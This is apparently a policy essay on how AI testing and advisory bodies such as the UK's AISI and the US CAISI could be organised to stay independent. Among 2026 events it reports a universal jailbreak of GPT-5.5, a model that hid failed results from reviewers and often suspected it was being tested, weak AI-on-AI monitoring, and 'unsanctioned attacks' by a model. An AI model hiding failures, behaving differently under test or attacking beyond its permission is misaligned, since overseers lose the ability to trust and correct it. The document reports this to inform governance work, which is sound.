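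On 2 June President Trump signed the executive order that gave the NSA a leading role in judging frontier models. About a week later, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the models it reviewed while the government put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays this from The Wall Street Journal, which cited unnamed sources. CAISI could still test models and work with other agencies.

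Officials had become more worried that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, which is a legitimate reason to be careful about publishing test results. But they also disagreed about who should do the work, as some thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. Only a week earlier, OpenAI, whose models CAISI tested, had called for CAISI to be strengthened, so it seemed to want a strong tester more than parts of the government did.

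The government's judgements about models were also becoming more consequential. In June it used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market, then worked with the company on their security before allowing them back, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). The public lost access to the centre's reports in the same month.

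On 4 August the White House showed a draft of its testing framework to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta. It planned to share the details only with companies that chose to take part. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Companies could comment on how the government would judge their products, but outside scientists who might have found the tests too lenient could not.

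That month, Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing. In September Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. The administration has not explained how it will monitor the companies.

By November the centre had its present name, CAISSI, which includes "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. The new name matters less than the April dismissal, but it was the centre's second change of name in under two years, and officials needed no vote in Congress for either.

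In an Associated Press article published on 8 November, two anonymous former officials said the government had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that officials might change or play down findings to please the AI industry. The article doesn't describe any case of this, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

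A reasonable defence of the arrangement is that being close to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. A tester with a budget of $10 million a year needs both, and accurate findings are of little use if nobody senior reads them. AISI's position near the prime minister has helped it get attention. But despite its new connection, the American centre had no permanent head or larger budget by November, and it was still not publishing. Unlike a formal line to the White House, informal reporting may also leave no record of who asked for what, which would make it hard for Congress to find out whether an official changed a finding.

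### AISI's access to models

AISI is a directorate of the Cabinet Office, and no Act of Parliament created it. Its director therefore has no statutory term of office, its staff have no legal right to publish, and companies have no duty to show it their models. The companies mostly do so anyway, but the arrangement failed in two ways during 2026.

AISI's red team took six hours to find a "universal jailbreak" for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, meaning one method that got past the safeguards on many kinds of request. OpenAI then changed the safeguards and reported that its own outside testers had confirmed the fix. AISI was unable to test the final version properly, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). AISI could tell ministers that the earlier safeguards had failed, but ministers had to rely on OpenAI's statement that the new ones worked.

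The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI in September, and AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* describes how the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, questioned Burnham about it in the Commons. On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from AISI. The technology journalist Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. The first refusal may have been Anthropic's own choice or an early effect of pressure from the White House.

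*White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared them with partners. That would justify a delay of some weeks. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes a blunter reason, "Because they're American companies", which would also apply to every future model.

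The companies could in theory have refused, but Anthropic had good reason to treat a request from the White House as an order. Earlier in the year, the administration had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". In June, the administration had taken two of the company's models off the market. Goodwill towards AISI was not enough to prevent the interruption, even though in the same month as the interruption Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was publicly asking governments to "pace the frontier".

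The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its position. American developers could again give Britain early access without upsetting the White House, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the interruption lasted 17 days, which is the time between the Politico report and the Telegraph's. It may have lasted longer, because Anthropic had withheld a model before the Politico report, and the reversal allowed companies to share their models but did not require them to.

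AISI had been testing about 15 models a year, or one every 24 days on average, so it may have missed only one or two tests during the interruption. Missing even one could matter a great deal if that model was the most capable yet. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think AISI could be an honest broker between countries, since neither the United States nor China created it. September's events make that harder to believe, because a body can't be fully independent of the United States if it needs American permission to see American models.

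### AISI and Parliament

Parliament has less access to AISI than AISI has to AI companies. On 7 September Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons Business and Trade Committee, wrote to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, about a meeting the committee had been trying to arrange since July. Byrne said this was "not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament" and wanted an answer by 15 September.

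The delay may have had more to do with overwork than reluctance, since Burnham abolished AISI's department in July and AISI's cyber test went wrong on the 28th. But the episode also shows how unclear AISI's accountability is. AISI belongs to the Cabinet Office, while Byrne's committee scrutinises the business department. The minister for AI, to whom Byrne copied the letter, works in both. The business department is responsible for AI adoption, so the same minister has an interest in companies using AI quickly and in AISI's warnings about it.

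Even a prompt meeting would not have made AISI independent of ministers, because long-standing Whitehall rules require civil servants to give evidence to select committees on their ministers' behalf and under their directions. When Kyle announced the institute's new name in 2025, he promised to update both Houses on its work himself. Narayan's statement in September 2026 continued the practice. Parliament therefore gets regular news of AISI, but much of it comes through a minister who can choose what to emphasise.

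### The November letter

The most important advice the AI Security Institute has made public is the four-page letter of 29 November 2026. De Zoete and Nate Burnikell, whom the institute describes as its directors, signed it. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes it at length.

There are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend, and no reliable evidence that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable models. Meanwhile, companies are handing more of their development work to the models. According to Anthropic, AI led 26 per cent of the company's research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. OpenAI valued its research agents' work in September at roughly twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares. If this continues, AI systems could do more and more of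 the work of building their successors, which would speed up progress while weakening people's ability to monitor the systems. The directors concluded that capabilities could advance faster than oversight, though they said they were "highly uncertain".

AISI's own tests support parts of the argument. Narayan had told Parliament that the doubling time for cyber tasks was five months, and *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that it had earlier been eight. The shorter doubling time raises growth over a year from almost threefold to more than fivefold.

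AISI had also tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The model hid failed results from reviewers, and in 85 per cent of runs it suspected that someone was testing it. When AISI had it check transcripts for known safety violations, it missed them in 19 per cent of cases. It missed them in 51 per cent when it had access to the chain of thought, the working that a model writes out before it answers. Seeing more of the evidence made the model worse at the job, which is a problem for plans to use one AI model to supervise another.

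The letter is a good example of how combining the missions can improve advice. Routine testing showed the trend in cyber abilities, and research gave the directors grounds for judging how far safety methods would extend. But the figures on automated research came from the companies. AISI has access to their models, but much less to the work inside their laboratories, where the danger from automated research would first appear.

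It is harder to say how much independence the letter shows. In it, the AI Security Institute told the prime minister something alarming in plain language, and gave an unflattering account of what companies can't yet control. The next day, 30 November, it published a longer explanation for outsiders. *Technical primer* points out that people still set research priorities and that progress could slow down as well as speed up. An institute that wanted only to frighten people into giving it more money would have had little reason to mention either.

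But AISI published the letter because Burnham asked it to, according to the Prime Minister's Office. He quoted its conclusion to a parliamentary committee that afternoon, when he called for an international agreement on AI and announced a new Cabinet committee that he would chair. The letter supported what he wanted to do. Some companies may not have objected to it either, since Amodei had already called for a slower pace.

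A letter warning that one of the government's own AI projects was unsafe would be a much better test of AISI's independence from ministers. AISI may have written one, but only ministers would know, and nothing obliges them to publish it.

### How research and testing affect independence

Research makes the leaders of an advisory body harder to dismiss quietly, as Astin's case showed. It also makes the staff less afraid of dismissal, because a well-known AI researcher can find a better-paid job within weeks. But that job will often be at one of the companies whose models the researcher has been testing. Someone on a two-year contract who hopes to join OpenAI afterwards has a reason not to offend it. Operations give ministers better excuses to dismiss an advisory body's leaders. A minister who already wanted to replace AISI's leaders could have cited the July accident, but a disappointing research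 paper would not have been a good enough excuse.

Operational work tends to protect a body's income, since ministers notice when tests stop. But it can also make the body dependent on whoever wants the work done, as happened with the Bureau of Standards and the armed forces. AISI's money comes from the Treasury. The autumn 2026 Budget put another £500 million into a group of projects that included frontier AI testing, cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. If a body's budget grows when ministers are worried, it has some reason to alarm them. The admissions of uncertainty in the letter and the primer suggest that AISI has resisted this incentive so far.

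Research also gives staff more say over which questions they study. Companies decide when a new model needs testing, and ministers decide when they want advice. In November Burnham gave AISI the task of publishing proposals for international standards before the G20 met in Miami on 14 and 15 December, which left about two weeks. A research programme lets staff study a subject before ministers or companies ask about it, if urgent tasks leave them time.

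Researchers expect to publish, and many would not join a body that forbade it. But operations such as testing often give a body a fair reason to withhold some results, which can contain a company's secrets or help an attacker. Officials can then use that reason to withhold research that would do no harm. This may have happened at CAISI. The June instruction was about reviews of particular models, but by November the centre had stopped publishing its research as well.

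For access, testing is what gets AISI through the door, and research makes companies more willing to open it, because they want to know about flaws that only skilled people can find. The same dependence could make AISI cautious about what it publishes. Suppose a critical report would do the public an amount of good *B*. With probability *p*, the company responds by withholding its next *n* models, and testing each of them early would have been worth *v*. Publishing does more good than harm only if

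*B* > *pnv*

If *p* is 0.2, *n* is 10 and *v* is 1, the report has to be worth more than two ordinary tests. *n* is large because only a handful of companies make the leading models. If hundreds of small developers made them, *n* would be small for each, and AISI could risk annoying one. Research on open-weight models reduces *v*, because when an open model catches up a few months later, AISI can learn some of what it missed. AISI could also reduce *p* by agreeing with companies in advance on what it will publish, so that a critical report would not seem hostile.

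AISI has published several findings that OpenAI would presumably have preferred to keep private, including those on GPT-6 Astra's unsanctioned attacks. This is fairly good evidence that voluntary access has not silenced AISI, but it is not conclusive, because outsiders can't know how many findings AISI chose to leave out.

### Combined missions or weak legal protection?

Most of what went wrong in 2026 would probably have happened to a body with a single mission too. No law would have stopped officials from dismissing the head of a pure research centre in April, renaming the centre, or asking its staff to report to the White House. Byrne's committee would also have had trouble getting a meeting with a purely advisory institute if nothing required its director to attend.

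The June instruction is the best evidence that combining these roles weakens independence. A separate research centre that never handled secret test results would have been harder to silence on security grounds. It would also have known less about the newest models, so some of what it published would have been less useful.

The September interruption had yet another cause. It affected AISI because AISI tests unreleased models, but any other British body running those tests would have had the same problem. Stronger British law would not have changed the fact that the companies were American and anxious not to offend the US government.

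Domestic legal protection also has limits. In the United States, Congress had protected members of two federal boards from dismissal without good cause, yet in May 2025 the Supreme Court let Trump keep dismissed members out of office while their lawsuits continued. In Britain, a government with a majority in the Commons can usually repeal a law. But repeal takes longer than moving AISI to another part of government, which took Burnham less than a week, and it requires a public vote in Parliament, where ministers have to explain themselves.

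A right to publish would probably help more than a protected director. Astin kept his job because other scientists knew what the bureau had found and could say it was right. If the bureau's battery tests had been secret, Weeks could have dismissed him for being unscientific, and nobody outside the government could have disagreed.

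## Ways to organise an AI advisory body

Parliament could give almost any body a right to publish, whether it was part of the Cabinet Office or based at a university. The government would still have to decide who employs the researchers, advisers and testers. There are at least five ways to arrange this.

| Design | Who does research | Who advises | Who runs operations | Who pays | Who can dismiss the head |
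|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined institute | Its own staff | The institute | The institute | Government | Ministers |
| Adviser with a laboratory | Its own staff | The adviser | Another agency or private testers | Government | Ministers, or a board if the law creates one |
| Adviser that buys research | Universities and firms | A small permanent staff | Contractors or another agency | Government, one contract at a time | Ministers |
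| Contractor-run laboratory | The laboratory | The laboratory and its sponsoring department | Either of them | Government, through a long agreement | The operator, though the department can end the agreement |
| Endowed institute | Its own scholars | The same scholars, mostly in public | Somebody else | A permanent fund | Its own board |

Real bodies are often mixtures. AISI is a combined institute, for example, but it also pays outside researchers through its grants.

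### One institute for all three missions

The Federation of American Scientists' memo *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* is one of the most detailed plans for a combined institute. It proposes enlarging the American centre, then called CAISI, into a "CAISI+" with separate directorates for evaluations, emergency response and research. By law, the director would be the president's principal adviser on AI risks. The director could put warnings in the president's daily intelligence briefing and call emergency meetings of senior national security officials.

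The enlarged centre would cost $67 million to $155 million a year, up from $10 million now, plus $155 million to $275 million to set up. It would recruit 80 to 150 technical staff, so the annual budget would be roughly $0.8 million to $1 million per recruit, which has to cover computing, security and administration as well as salaries.

Secure computing presumably explains part of the set-up cost. Some tests require a model's weights (the numbers a developer sets by training it), and anyone who stole them could run the model. The memo therefore recommends a computing facility that has no outside connections and could withstand an attack by a foreign government. Without it, the centre could not safely hold the models it most needed to study. The facility could be small, with perhaps 128 to 512 advanced chips. An adviser that left testing to others would avoid this expense.

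CAISI+ would be more operational than AISI, because its director could trigger an emergency government response. That power would be useful if a model suddenly turned out to be dangerous. But a director who had called the president's advisers together over a model would find it awkward to report a week later that the test was wrong. The plan guards against this mainly through outside review, including an assessment by Congress's auditors after three years.

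Britain's best-known plan went further and joined research to regulation. Tony Blair, a former prime minister, and William Hague, a former Conservative leader, put their names to it in June 2023. In *A New National Purpose* (2023), Macon-Cooney, Phillips and colleagues proposed a national laboratory called Sentinel to test, understand and control advanced AI. Sentinel would become the "brain" of a British regulator and later of an international one. They argued that nobody yet knew enough about AI to write lasting rules, so regulators would have to keep doing research. Companies would at first share their code and other details voluntarily, though the law might later require it.

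The report did not give Sentinel a budget. It mentioned that Google DeepMind had been spending about £1 billion a year, and argued that Britain should fund Sentinel only if it could be globally relevant. AISI has since become influential on about a fifteenth of DeepMind's spending, which suggests that a body that only studies AI models needs far less money than one that builds them.

Blair and Hague also wanted to wind down the Alan Turing Institute, which they thought had failed to keep Britain at the forefront of AI. Its director, Adrian Smith, told Times Higher Education that their comments were "ill-informed" and that the institute was uniquely placed to advise the government. Smith was defending his own organisation, but he had a point, because closing an established institute loses some expertise immediately and a replacement takes years to build up its own.

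Sentinel was to have the same freedoms as ARIA, the government's funder of high-risk research, which doesn't have to follow ordinary public procurement rules. Chi Onwurah, chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked in a 2026 letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, why ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford, could keep that post while taking a senior role at Anthropic. She called this a clear conflict of interest and asked whether some conflicts were too serious for a chair to manage by staying out of particular decisions. Independence from ministers would not have prevented a similar conflict at Sentinel, so it would have needed its own rules on outside jobs.

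### Putting AISI into law

The Tony Blair Institute argued against making AISI a regulator in *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), which it wrote after consulting companies, academics and campaigners. It proposed an independent technical body established in law but without the power to enforce rules, because it thought companies would stop trusting AISI if it could punish them. Under the proposal, Parliament would give AISI a mandate to share information with regulators and the public for defined purposes, while protecting trade secrets.

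The paper cited the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government advisory body on data and AI. Ministers had meant to make it independent but never did, which made it less effective, according to the paper. The paper presented the National Data Guardian, who advises on the use of patients' information, as a better model. The guardian is legally independent of the health department but has no regulatory powers, because the Information Commissioner's Office enforces data protection law.

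The government accepted part of this. When the institute was still called the AI Safety Institute, ministers promised to put it on a statutory footing, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. In July 2025 an MP asked whether ministers would give the AI Security Institute statutory powers, and the minister pointed to existing regulators instead, as Lloyd did in the Lords that October. A statutory footing is different from statutory powers, so the reply did not formally break the promise. But speakers at the event in Parliament in September 2026 were still asking for the statutory footing.

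ControlAI, a campaign group, would go further and turn AISI itself into an independent regulator. A parliamentary committee on human rights wants a new oversight body "with teeth" to regulate the whole AI supply chain (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*). A new regulator would cost more than adding powers to AISI and would have to compete for the same specialists. But it would let AISI keep the companies' trust, which the Blair institute wanted to protect.

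In the United States, the House science committee approved a bill in June 2026 by Republican congressman Jay Obernolte to write the American centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* argued that Congress should also fund well-paid, nonpartisan technical staff. This funding matters because a law that keeps an organisation in existence does not ensure that it retains good staff.

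A statute costs little compared with a laboratory, but its main drawback is that it goes out of date. A law passed in 2023 might have fixed AISI's tasks before anyone had thought of studying AI agents that attack real companies during tests. The Blair institute's solution was to leave technical details such as thresholds and methods out of the Act.

### Research and advice together, testing elsewhere

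An adviser can keep its laboratory and leave routine testing to another organisation, as Dstl did when QinetiQ took over the defence ministry's test ranges. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gives this arrangement some support. It describes four possible international bodies, including a commission to establish what experts agree on and a safety project to do technical research. A short section on combining functions calls these two "an obvious pairing". The commission could start doing research to fill gaps in the evidence, or the researchers could gradually take on summarising what is known.

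They did not suggest adding their proposed standards and monitoring organisation to that pair, perhaps because they wanted a buffer between scientific experts and officials with political interests. But the section is only a few sentences long and doesn't compare the drawbacks of combining and separating these functions. They also say that other groupings might work better. The section shows that research and advice go together naturally, but not that testing should be done elsewhere.

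Somebody else would then have to run the tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined an American framework that relied on private assessors, an industry that hardly exists yet. It argued that government testers could be faster and more independent, because there are only about five leading developers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* proposed dividing the work among several organisations. One would define what "safe" and "tested" mean, without industry funding. Others would provide the infrastructure and carry out the evaluations.

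An adviser in this position could criticise the tests freely, because it had not run them, and release dates would not interrupt its research. But it would need its own access to unreleased models, which is hard for even one body to get. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), AISI was the only organisation outside the United States to receive early access to Mythos. Each extra recipient increases the risk of a leak, so a developer that trusted the testing agency might still refuse the adviser.

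### Buying the research

A government could also employ a few advisers and pay outsiders for the research those advisers need. This is the cheapest of the five designs to start and the easiest to stop. Japan's institute has worked mostly in this way. The British health department's difficulties in commissioning medical research show that the people who commission research need to be scientists themselves.

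The advisers can only buy AI tests that somebody sells. The Blair institute suggested that the government use advance market commitments to encourage firms to offer them. The buyer promises, before a product exists, to pay for it if it meets a set standard, so that firms can invest in making it. Governments and charities have used these commitments for vaccines. They suit products that the buyer can describe in advance, such as 200 tests of a chatbot's medical advice, but a test for an ability that nobody has thought of yet is much harder to specify.

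Testing firms might also work for the developers they assess. A firm that earned 5 per cent of its income from the government and 60 per cent from AI companies would have a reason to keep the companies happy. The government could refuse to hire such firms, but in a new industry it might then have very few left to choose from.

### RAND and the contractor-run laboratory

The RAND Corporation began in 1945 as a project inside the Douglas Aircraft Company. The US Army Air Forces wanted to keep some of the scientists who had helped them during the war, and a company could hire people more easily than the government. But Douglas also built aircraft, so if its researchers advised the air force to buy a new kind of bomber, Douglas might bid to make it. Rival manufacturers were wary of showing their plans to a Douglas project, and Douglas worried that the air force would deny it contracts to avoid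 looking biased. In 1948 RAND became an independent non-profit corporation, and the air force continued to pay for its research.

In *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, Wallsten (2026) describes how, over about fifteen years, the new RAND Corporation and researchers connected with it developed much of the vocabulary of nuclear strategy. One example is second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Wallsten adds that nobody can know whether the same ideas would have appeared without RAND.

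RAND now runs several *federally funded research and development centres*. The US government funds these centres, and universities, non-profit organisations or companies run them. The California Institute of Technology, for example, runs the Jet Propulsion Laboratory for NASA. Federal procurement rules let these centres see government and company information that an ordinary contractor can't. In return, a centre must be objective, avoid conflicts of interest and keep the agency that sponsors it fully informed about its affairs. It may not use its privileged position to compete with private firms. Its agreement lasts no more than five years, and the agency must review the need for the centre before renewing the agreement.

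These rules deal fairly well with the problem RAND had at Douglas, but they do much less about dependence on the sponsor, which supplies most of the money and decides whether to renew the agreement.

RAND's work in Vietnam shows how a sponsor's preferences can affect which findings get attention. In the mid-1960s RAND staff interviewed prisoners and defectors from the Viet Cong, the communist fighters in the south. The first team described a disciplined and committed enemy. Leon Gouré then took over the project and reported that American bombing was damaging the fighters' morale. The air force, which was doing much of the bombing, welcomed this. Konrad Kellen, a RAND analyst, later studied the interviews and concluded that the enemy was nowhere near giving up. Gouré may well have believed his optimistic reading, and RAND did let Kellen disagree. But the conclusion that suited the sponsor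 got much more attention when it mattered. Wallsten attributes RAND's mistakes in Vietnam to its assumption that people behave rationally, but that doesn't explain why Gouré and Kellen disagreed about the same interviews.

Sponsors can also take control of the work. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* notes that the Energy Department increased its oversight of its laboratories after complaints about how it managed them, and then faced complaints of micromanagement. It cites a panel of experts who thought good sponsors decide what a laboratory should find out and let the laboratory decide how. The memo also mentions mission creep and doubts about whether agencies consider alternatives before they renew a centre's agreement.

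The rules also do not always keep industry out. In 2006 the president of the Institute for Defense Analyses, which runs centres for the Pentagon, resigned after criticism of his seat on the board of a company that supplied parts for the F-22 fighter. The institute had been studying how the Pentagon should buy the aircraft. Government investigators concluded that he had broken the institute's conflict-of-interest rules but had not influenced the study.

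The national AI laboratory in the memo would be a new centre of this kind for the Commerce Department. Its main advantage would be pay, because contractors don't have to follow the federal pay cap. People who have just finished a doctorate often earn twice that cap at AI companies, and senior researchers can earn five times as much or more. The laboratory could start with dozens of researchers for a few tens of millions of dollars a year. The memo's example of a full-sized version is the Software Engineering Institute, which has about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million. Recent centres have taken around 18 months to set up, which is a long time given how quickly AI changes.

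The laboratory would do fundamental research and also respond quickly to new models, so urgent tests could displace long-term work, as they could at AISI. Its missions would also conflict, because it would support the Commerce Department's efforts to sell American companies' AI abroad while looking for security flaws in those companies' models. The department would still need its own experts to judge the laboratory's work. The memo would give that job to the existing American centre, so the laboratory would add to the government's AI staff rather than replace them.

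*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a third plan from the Federation of American Scientists, would have the Defense Department appoint some of its existing centres as outside assessors to check the NSA, which both sets the standard for dangerous hacking ability and decides which models meet it. The centres already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and don't depend on AI companies for money. But the NSA is part of the Defense Department, so the same department would fund both the assessors and the agency they were checking. Centres sponsored by another department would be a better choice, if enough of their staff had the necessary clearances.

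### An endowed institute

Wallsten's own proposal is an institute of about fourteen scholars who would study how governments, companies and other countries respond to one another over AI. It would cost about $12 million a year and be some distance from any capital city. Donors would permanently give up control of their money so that no funder could direct the institute's work.

Wallsten based this design on how other bodies had failed. Officials changed the American centre's purpose within two years of its creation. Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute, an influential AI research group, in 2024, although donors were still willing to support it. Bodies that depend on AI companies tend to seek consensus. Wallsten also counts AISI's 2025 name change as political damage, but this is less convincing because AISI's budget and responsibilities have grown since then.

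Independence of this kind needs a lot of money at the start. If the fund paid out 4 per cent a year, an income of $12 million would require

$12 million / 0.04 = $300 million

or more than three years of AISI's entire budget. A smaller fund would have to spend its capital or find new donors, who might want a say in the research.

The institute would not need access to AI companies' models. Wallsten points out that strategists such as Thomas Schelling and Albert Wohlstetter didn't need uranium to think about deterrence. But Wohlstetter's study of how a surprise attack might destroy American bombers on the ground used secret information about air force bases, which RAND could get because it worked for the air force. Scholars who knew only what AI companies chose to publish would be in a weaker position. They could analyse whether a treaty gave countries a reason to cheat, but they couldn't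 tell a minister whether a model about to be released was safe.

Nobody outside the institute could dismiss its head, and Wallsten recognises that this would protect bad work as well as good. The founders' choice of board would shape the institute for decades, so the rules would have to limit the founders' influence too. Wallsten thinks the institute should change its design or close if its research has not affected any decision after five years. Outside reviewers would have to judge that, since few institutes would vote to close themselves.

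### Ten days before a release

To compare the designs, suppose that a British tester is examining a model that an American company will release in ten days. In three of ten attempts, the model breaks into a kind of computer network that many hospitals use. No earlier model could break into this kind of network.

Luck is an unlikely explanation. If the model's true success rate were only 5 per cent, the chance of three or more successes in ten attempts would be about 1 per cent. A mistake in the test is more worrying. For example, someone might have left a password in a file that the model could read, and repeating the test would produce the same wrong result. To find such a mistake, someone has to examine the test or build a different one.

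| Design | Who learns of it first | Who may publish | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined institute | The institute's testers and director, then ministers | The institute, if ministers and its agreement with the company allow | Colleagues in the same institute |
| Adviser with a laboratory | The testing agency, then the adviser | The agency or the adviser, depending on their agreements | The adviser's laboratory, if it can get the model |
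| Adviser that buys research | The contractor, then the adviser | Whoever the contract names | A second contractor, if one is ready |
| Contractor-run laboratory | The laboratory, then its sponsoring department | Usually the department | Other teams in the laboratory, then the department's experts |
| Endowed institute | The company or a public tester; the scholars hear later | The scholars, once they know | Nobody at the institute before release |

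The table leaves out who can act because this is almost the same in every row. The company can delay the release or strengthen its safeguards, and British ministers can only ask it to. In June 2026, according to Hansard, a member of the House of Lords said that AISI had found ways round the safeguards on Mythos and Fable 5 before their launch and that Anthropic had released the model anyway. Reorganising AISI would not have given ministers the power to prevent a release.

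The designs do change how much time is left for persuasion. In a combined institute, the tester could tell the director on the first day, and researchers could inspect the test on the second. A minister might then phone the company with more than a week left before the release. Separate advisory and testing organisations could be nearly as fast, but only if both already had access to the model, because negotiating a second access agreement might take longer than ten days. An adviser who had to hire a contractor to check the result would almost certainly not have an answer before the release.

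The combined institute's check would be the fastest but the least independent. The tester's colleagues would know the test well, but they might share its author's assumptions or be reluctant to embarrass their own director. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of independent verification of companies' safety claims among the gaps in British law. Public testers' claims need verifying too, particularly when they could delay a product that millions of people are waiting for.

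A deadline can make a slow check useless. Under the framework that the Institute for Security and Technology examined, the American centre would have to evaluate each model before release but could not block the release, and the developer could go ahead if the centre missed the deadline. If checking the hospital result took four weeks, the model would have been public for 18 days by the time the check was finished.

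The American government's suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026 went wrong in a different way. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* reports that another company had found a way round the model's safeguards and told officials who had played no part in the earlier safety evaluations. The officials who could act learned of the problem from that company instead of from the government's own testers. However an advisory body is organised, someone should decide in advance whom its testers must tell about a problem, and how quickly.

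The endowed institute would be no help in those ten days, but afterwards its scholars could investigate why the company had gone ahead and what ministers had known. AISI staff would find that harder because they would have been involved.

### Safeguards inside a combined institute

Britain already has a combined institute, AISI, so it might get some of the benefits of the other designs by changing the institute's internal rules. Five kinds of safeguard are worth considering.

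**Separate budgets** can protect research money from urgent tests and keep companies from influencing the standards. The Council on Foreign Relations wants the work of defining a safe model to be funded only by non-industry money, while the Tony Blair Institute saw a strong case for having industry help pay for testing. An institute could do both if it kept the two accounts apart. However, this would make it harder to shift money when needs change. In the hospital case, the cyber team might need extra computing power that week while the research account had plenty to spare. The director could have a small reserve for such emergencies and report each use of it.

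**Publication rules** make it harder for officials to bury a result. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before the team makes it public. AISI could similarly promise to publish a summary of every test within 90 days, unless the director recorded a reason for withholding it and showed that reason to an outside reviewer. Some companies might then share less, and even a summary can help attackers find weaknesses. A 90-day rule also would not help the hospitals in the first ten days, so AISI would need a separate procedure for urgent warnings.

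**Outside review** catches mistakes that colleagues share. Government auditors would judge whether the enlarged American centre was effective, and the National Academies would study whether its science was rigorous. Reviews every few years can't correct an individual test, so AISI could also have outsiders repeat a random sample of its tests. In the earlier example, an institute with 100 researchers ran thirty tests a year, each taking 40 person-weeks. Repeating six would take 240 person-weeks, equal to about 5 per cent of the institute's time. If three of the thirty tests contained serious mistakes, the sample would include at least one of them about half the time.

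That is a reasonable price for a fair chance of finding a problem. Testers also have a reason to be careful if they know that someone may repeat their work. Finding the reviewers would be harder than paying them. They would need security clearance and the companies' permission to use the models, and they could not have worked recently at a leading AI company, which would rule out many of the best candidates.

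**Staff rotation** keeps researchers in touch with testing and shows testers how ministers use their results. The memo on a national AI laboratory recommends frequent staff exchanges between a laboratory and its sponsor for much the same reason. But a tester on a 24-month contract who spent six months with the policy team would lose a quarter of their testing time, and would need some of the rest to catch up on new models.

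Exchanges with companies are riskier. Ho and colleagues worried that an international safety project would draw researchers away from AI developers, and suggested letting some of them hold appointments at both. Those researchers would understand the newest models very well, but one of their employers would have a stake in the project's findings. At AISI, such researchers could therefore reasonably help design general methods but should not judge their own company's model.

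**Barriers between teams** limit who can influence a finding. In 2003 ten large American investment banks agreed to pay about $1.4 billion after regulators accused them of letting the search for business influence their analysts' advice to investors. The settlement stopped the banks from basing analysts' pay on investment banking revenue, and required lawyers or compliance staff to supervise many conversations between analysts and bankers. These rules made it riskier to pressure analysts, but ordinary conversation became slower and more formal.

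AISI would lose much of the benefit of combining its missions if its researchers and testers could not talk freely. Barriers between AISI and neighbouring bodies would do less harm. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced Leung's roles at AISI and the AI Taskforce on the same day. The taskforce probably gets better security advice as a result. But if the taskforce wanted to buy a model that AISI was testing, Leung could let colleagues judge that model.

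Inside AISI, the most useful barrier would be between the staff who negotiate access with companies and the staff who write up the findings. A negotiator who needs access to OpenAI's next model has a reason to soften a report on its last one. Negotiators have little technical knowledge to offer the report's writers, so separating the two groups would do almost no harm to the research.
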